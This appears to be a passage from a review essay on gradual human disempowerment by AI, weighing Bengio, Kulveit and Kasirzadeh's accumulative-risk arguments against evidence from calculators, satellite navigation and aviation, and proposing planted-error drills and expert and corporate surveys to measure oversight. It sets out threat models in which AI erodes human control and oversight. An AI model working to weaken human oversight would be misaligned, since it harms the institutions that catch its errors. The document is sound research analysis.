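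The paper also describes how a loss of influence in one system can spread to others. For example, a state that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of wages has less reason to educate workers or listen to them. In this account, skills decline largely as a result of this process, because employers and governments invest less in people's abilities when AI is cheaper. The evidence on colonoscopy or essay writing can therefore do little to confirm or refute the paper's argument. Figures on who earns a country's income, and on which decisions still need a person's agreement, would be more relevant.

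Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual and social effects might connect. People working with AI may produce things that don't reflect their values and still outcompete people working alone. For example, a charity worker might let a chatbot write appeals that he finds manipulative but that raise twice as much money. If other charities copied them, most appeals could soon be manipulative, although no fundraiser wanted that.

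### Calculators, satellite navigation and autopilots

The most natural objection to the fourth premise is that people have handed skills to machines many times before without losing control of society. Three cases have been studied enough to test this objection.

In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth-graders of average ability, who were still learning arithmetic. Sustained calculator use seemed to hold back their basic skills. Unlike chatbots, calculators almost never make mistakes, so nobody needs to oversee them and even a larger loss of skill would have been tolerable.

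There is some evidence that relying on satellite navigation may weaken spatial memory. In a 2020 study of 50 regular drivers, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that those who had used it more had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. Among the 13 drivers retested three years later, heavier use in the meantime was associated with a steeper decline. That follow-up group was very small, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the device, so something else may explain the decline. Society seems to have coped, since the signal rarely fails and lost drivers can read signs. But so many drivers depend on satellite navigation that an outage would leave a great many without directions at the same time.

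Aviation is the most useful comparison because pilots, like the doctors and caseworkers, have to take over when the machine fails. Macnamara and colleagues describe pilots whose ability to keep track of the flight had declined more than their ability to handle the controls. The consequences can be fatal, as when ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying, killing all 228 people on board.

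Yet flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated over the decades, though engines, radar and training improved too. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Aviation is therefore good evidence that institutions can make up for lost skill. But its checks are expensive, the law requires many of them, and a crash is impossible to overlook. A benefits office has no simulator for testing its staff, and it may never find out that it wrongly refused 500 people.

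Kulveit and colleagues respond to such comparisons by arguing that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people plenty of other thinking to do. A clerk who no longer added up columns could learn to analyse the accounts. If AI can analyse the accounts too, it is less clear what she should learn next. This is a reason to doubt that the historical record is a good guide to AI's effects, but it is an argument about future AI, not a finding.

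*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary checks may not work at all where AI changes a culture. Its reason is that people judge their culture by preferences which that culture has formed, so they may never feel a loss that would make them protest, vote differently or boycott a product. This difficulty is real, and it resembles the one about the student who has absorbed the fashion industry's ideas of beauty. But it makes the claim very hard to test, because contented users could equally be evidence of capture or evidence that nothing is wrong. People have also turned against customs they grew up with, such as smoking in restaurants, so a culture doesn't fully determine their preferences.

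### Accumulation and thresholds

For the last step, Bengio and colleagues rely on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by very powerful AI with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions interact and wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh writes about serious social harms from AI in general. Bengio and colleagues apply her idea to autonomy, and suggest that disruptions to individuals could add up across economic, political and social systems and cross a threshold.

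If harm begins only when losses pass a threshold, steady losses can look harmless for a long time. A hospital might have 20 pathologists who can diagnose cancer without AI, and need five of them to keep the service running when the AI fails and to teach newcomers. Nobody notices a difference as the number falls from 20 to six. Then two more retire, and a two-week AI outage that would once have been a nuisance brings diagnosis to a halt. The hospital could borrow pathologists from elsewhere, unless every other hospital has let its numbers fall too.

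Nobody knows whether society has thresholds like this for oversight, or where they would be. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risk with climate change and the build-up of nuclear weapons, but scientists can measure carbon dioxide and governments can count warheads, while accumulating AI risk has no comparable measure. Small harms can also prompt people to fix problems before the harms accumulate. For example, when one lawyer gets into trouble over false citations, other lawyers learn to be careful.

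*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, challenges the assumption in gradual scenarios that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because a society whose hospitals and courts are failing might also struggle to build data centres and keep them supplied with electricity. AI would then stop improving, or people would have to take work back from it.

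Even a serious weakening need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. The hospital without pathologists might need ten years to train new ones, and patients would die in the meantime, but the hospital could recover.

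Bengio and colleagues write that these possibilities "currently remain highly speculative", and that researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure such effects. This is a fair assessment, since the first premise has partial support, the evidence from aviation counts against the fourth, and the second has hardly been tested. But a minister would be wrong to read "speculative" as "unlikely", because a lack of findings isn't evidence against an effect that nobody can measure.

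### What an aggregate measure could look like

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for estimates of how much influence people have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sketches the simplest kind of estimate, a single score from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence. The paper acknowledges that this score doesn't show how influence is distributed. A country could score 0.7 because everyone has a fair say or because a small elite decides nearly everything.

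Sharma and colleagues' method of rating conversations is another starting point. If several companies ran the same analysis every year and outsiders could check it, the results would show whether more users were handing over their decisions, but not whether institutions still catch mistakes.

To find that out, a government could extend the idea of reliance drills from single employers to a whole sector. Each year it would give the same ten flawed AI recommendations to 100 benefits offices in a test environment, mixed with sound ones, and record who catches what. The average alone would be misleading:

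| | Offices that catch each flaw | Average caught | Flaws that no office catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 of 100, for all ten flaws | 60% | 0 |
| Country B | All 100 for six flaws, none for the other four | 60% | 4 |

The staff are equally good on average in both countries. In country A, every flaw will be noticed by at least one office, which can warn the rest. In country B, four flaws that every office misses could go on harming claimants indefinitely. A measure of systemic risk has to include whether offices miss the same flaws, which studies of individual performance leave out.

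The government could also record how many staff can decide a claim without AI and how long an office needs to resume work by hand after the AI fails. These figures, with the earlier ones, would test the argument's conclusion that oversight is weakening. They would not measure autonomy as a whole, since staff might catch every error at work and still let a chatbot make their personal decisions.

### Pressure to adopt quickly

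Such measurements take time, and Bengio and colleagues warn that organisations and governments have incentives to deploy AI before anyone has carefully evaluated its effects or put safeguards in place. AI use is spreading quickly among US companies with at least 250 employees, rising from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent in August, according to Census Bureau figures that Saeri and colleagues cite. By comparison, the full drop in the Chinese pupils' exam scores took about two years to appear. A company that finds no loss of skill among its staff after a three-month trial of an assistant has therefore learned very little about how they will perform in the third year of use.

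Competition adds to the pressure to use AI, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to remove human oversight even where managers would prefer to keep it. This pressure could also make AI's effects harder to study, because once every office uses AI, researchers will have no comparison group.

Delay has drawbacks too, but organisations seldom introduce a system everywhere at once. A health service could draw lots to decide which hospitals get the AI first, then compare them with those that get it later, while barely slowing the rollout.

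### How experts rate the risk

With so little direct evidence, researchers have asked experts for their judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

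The list came from the AI Risk Repository, whose categories for overreliance and loss of agency cover most of section 2.3.2, including emotional dependence. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030. At the start, 111 experts said they had expertise in overreliance and 127 in loss of agency.

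Overreliance came 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have been swayed by what is prominent outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible, because the scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and breaches of privacy, but not loss of skill or judgement. Five years is also a short horizon for a harm that is supposed to build up slowly.

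Experts gave each of the 24 risks, including these two, more than a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps against it. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Overreliance could cause losses on that scale without a collapse of oversight. One expert remarked that a single court case with invented citations could easily cost $10,000, and ten million mistakes of that size would add up to $100 billion.

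The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed most over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. If 100 experts put the chance at 2 per cent and 11 put it at 35 per cent, the average is just over 5 per cent, although none of them gave that estimate. People who study AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and in forecasting research, specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled general forecasters do.

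The experts also disagreed about who is responsible. One thought users should bear most of the responsibility for losing their agency, while another blamed developers, whose designs determine how much control users keep. A third, writing about overreliance, pointed to the firms that deploy AI, because they have reasons to ignore safeguards that work. The study is useful as a record of informed opinion, but we can't use it to judge whether the five-step argument is sound, because nobody asked the experts about its premises.

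### What large companies say

If the firms that deploy AI are responsible, they should at least mention the problem. For *Unmitigated?*, published in October 2026, Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 companies and recorded whether each company acknowledged any of the same 24 risks. The companies were the world's 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900.

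| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | Those of the largest 100 in "extremely vulnerable" sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 59% |

The last column covers companies in sectors that the Delphi experts judged extremely vulnerable to the risk in question. Even in these sectors, about seven in eight companies did not mention overreliance. Only companies in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, acknowledged a loss of human agency.

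These figures don't show how many companies act on overreliance. For example, a bank may require two people to approve every AI recommendation on a loan and describe this as quality control. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely stated which risk it addressed. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers chose the companies.

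Saeri and colleagues want rules requiring companies to report the risks they face and the measures they take against each. As a precedent, they cite the United Kingdom's requirement that listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Emissions can be measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for overreliance yet. Until there is one, a rule could require companies to publish the share of planted errors their staff caught each year.
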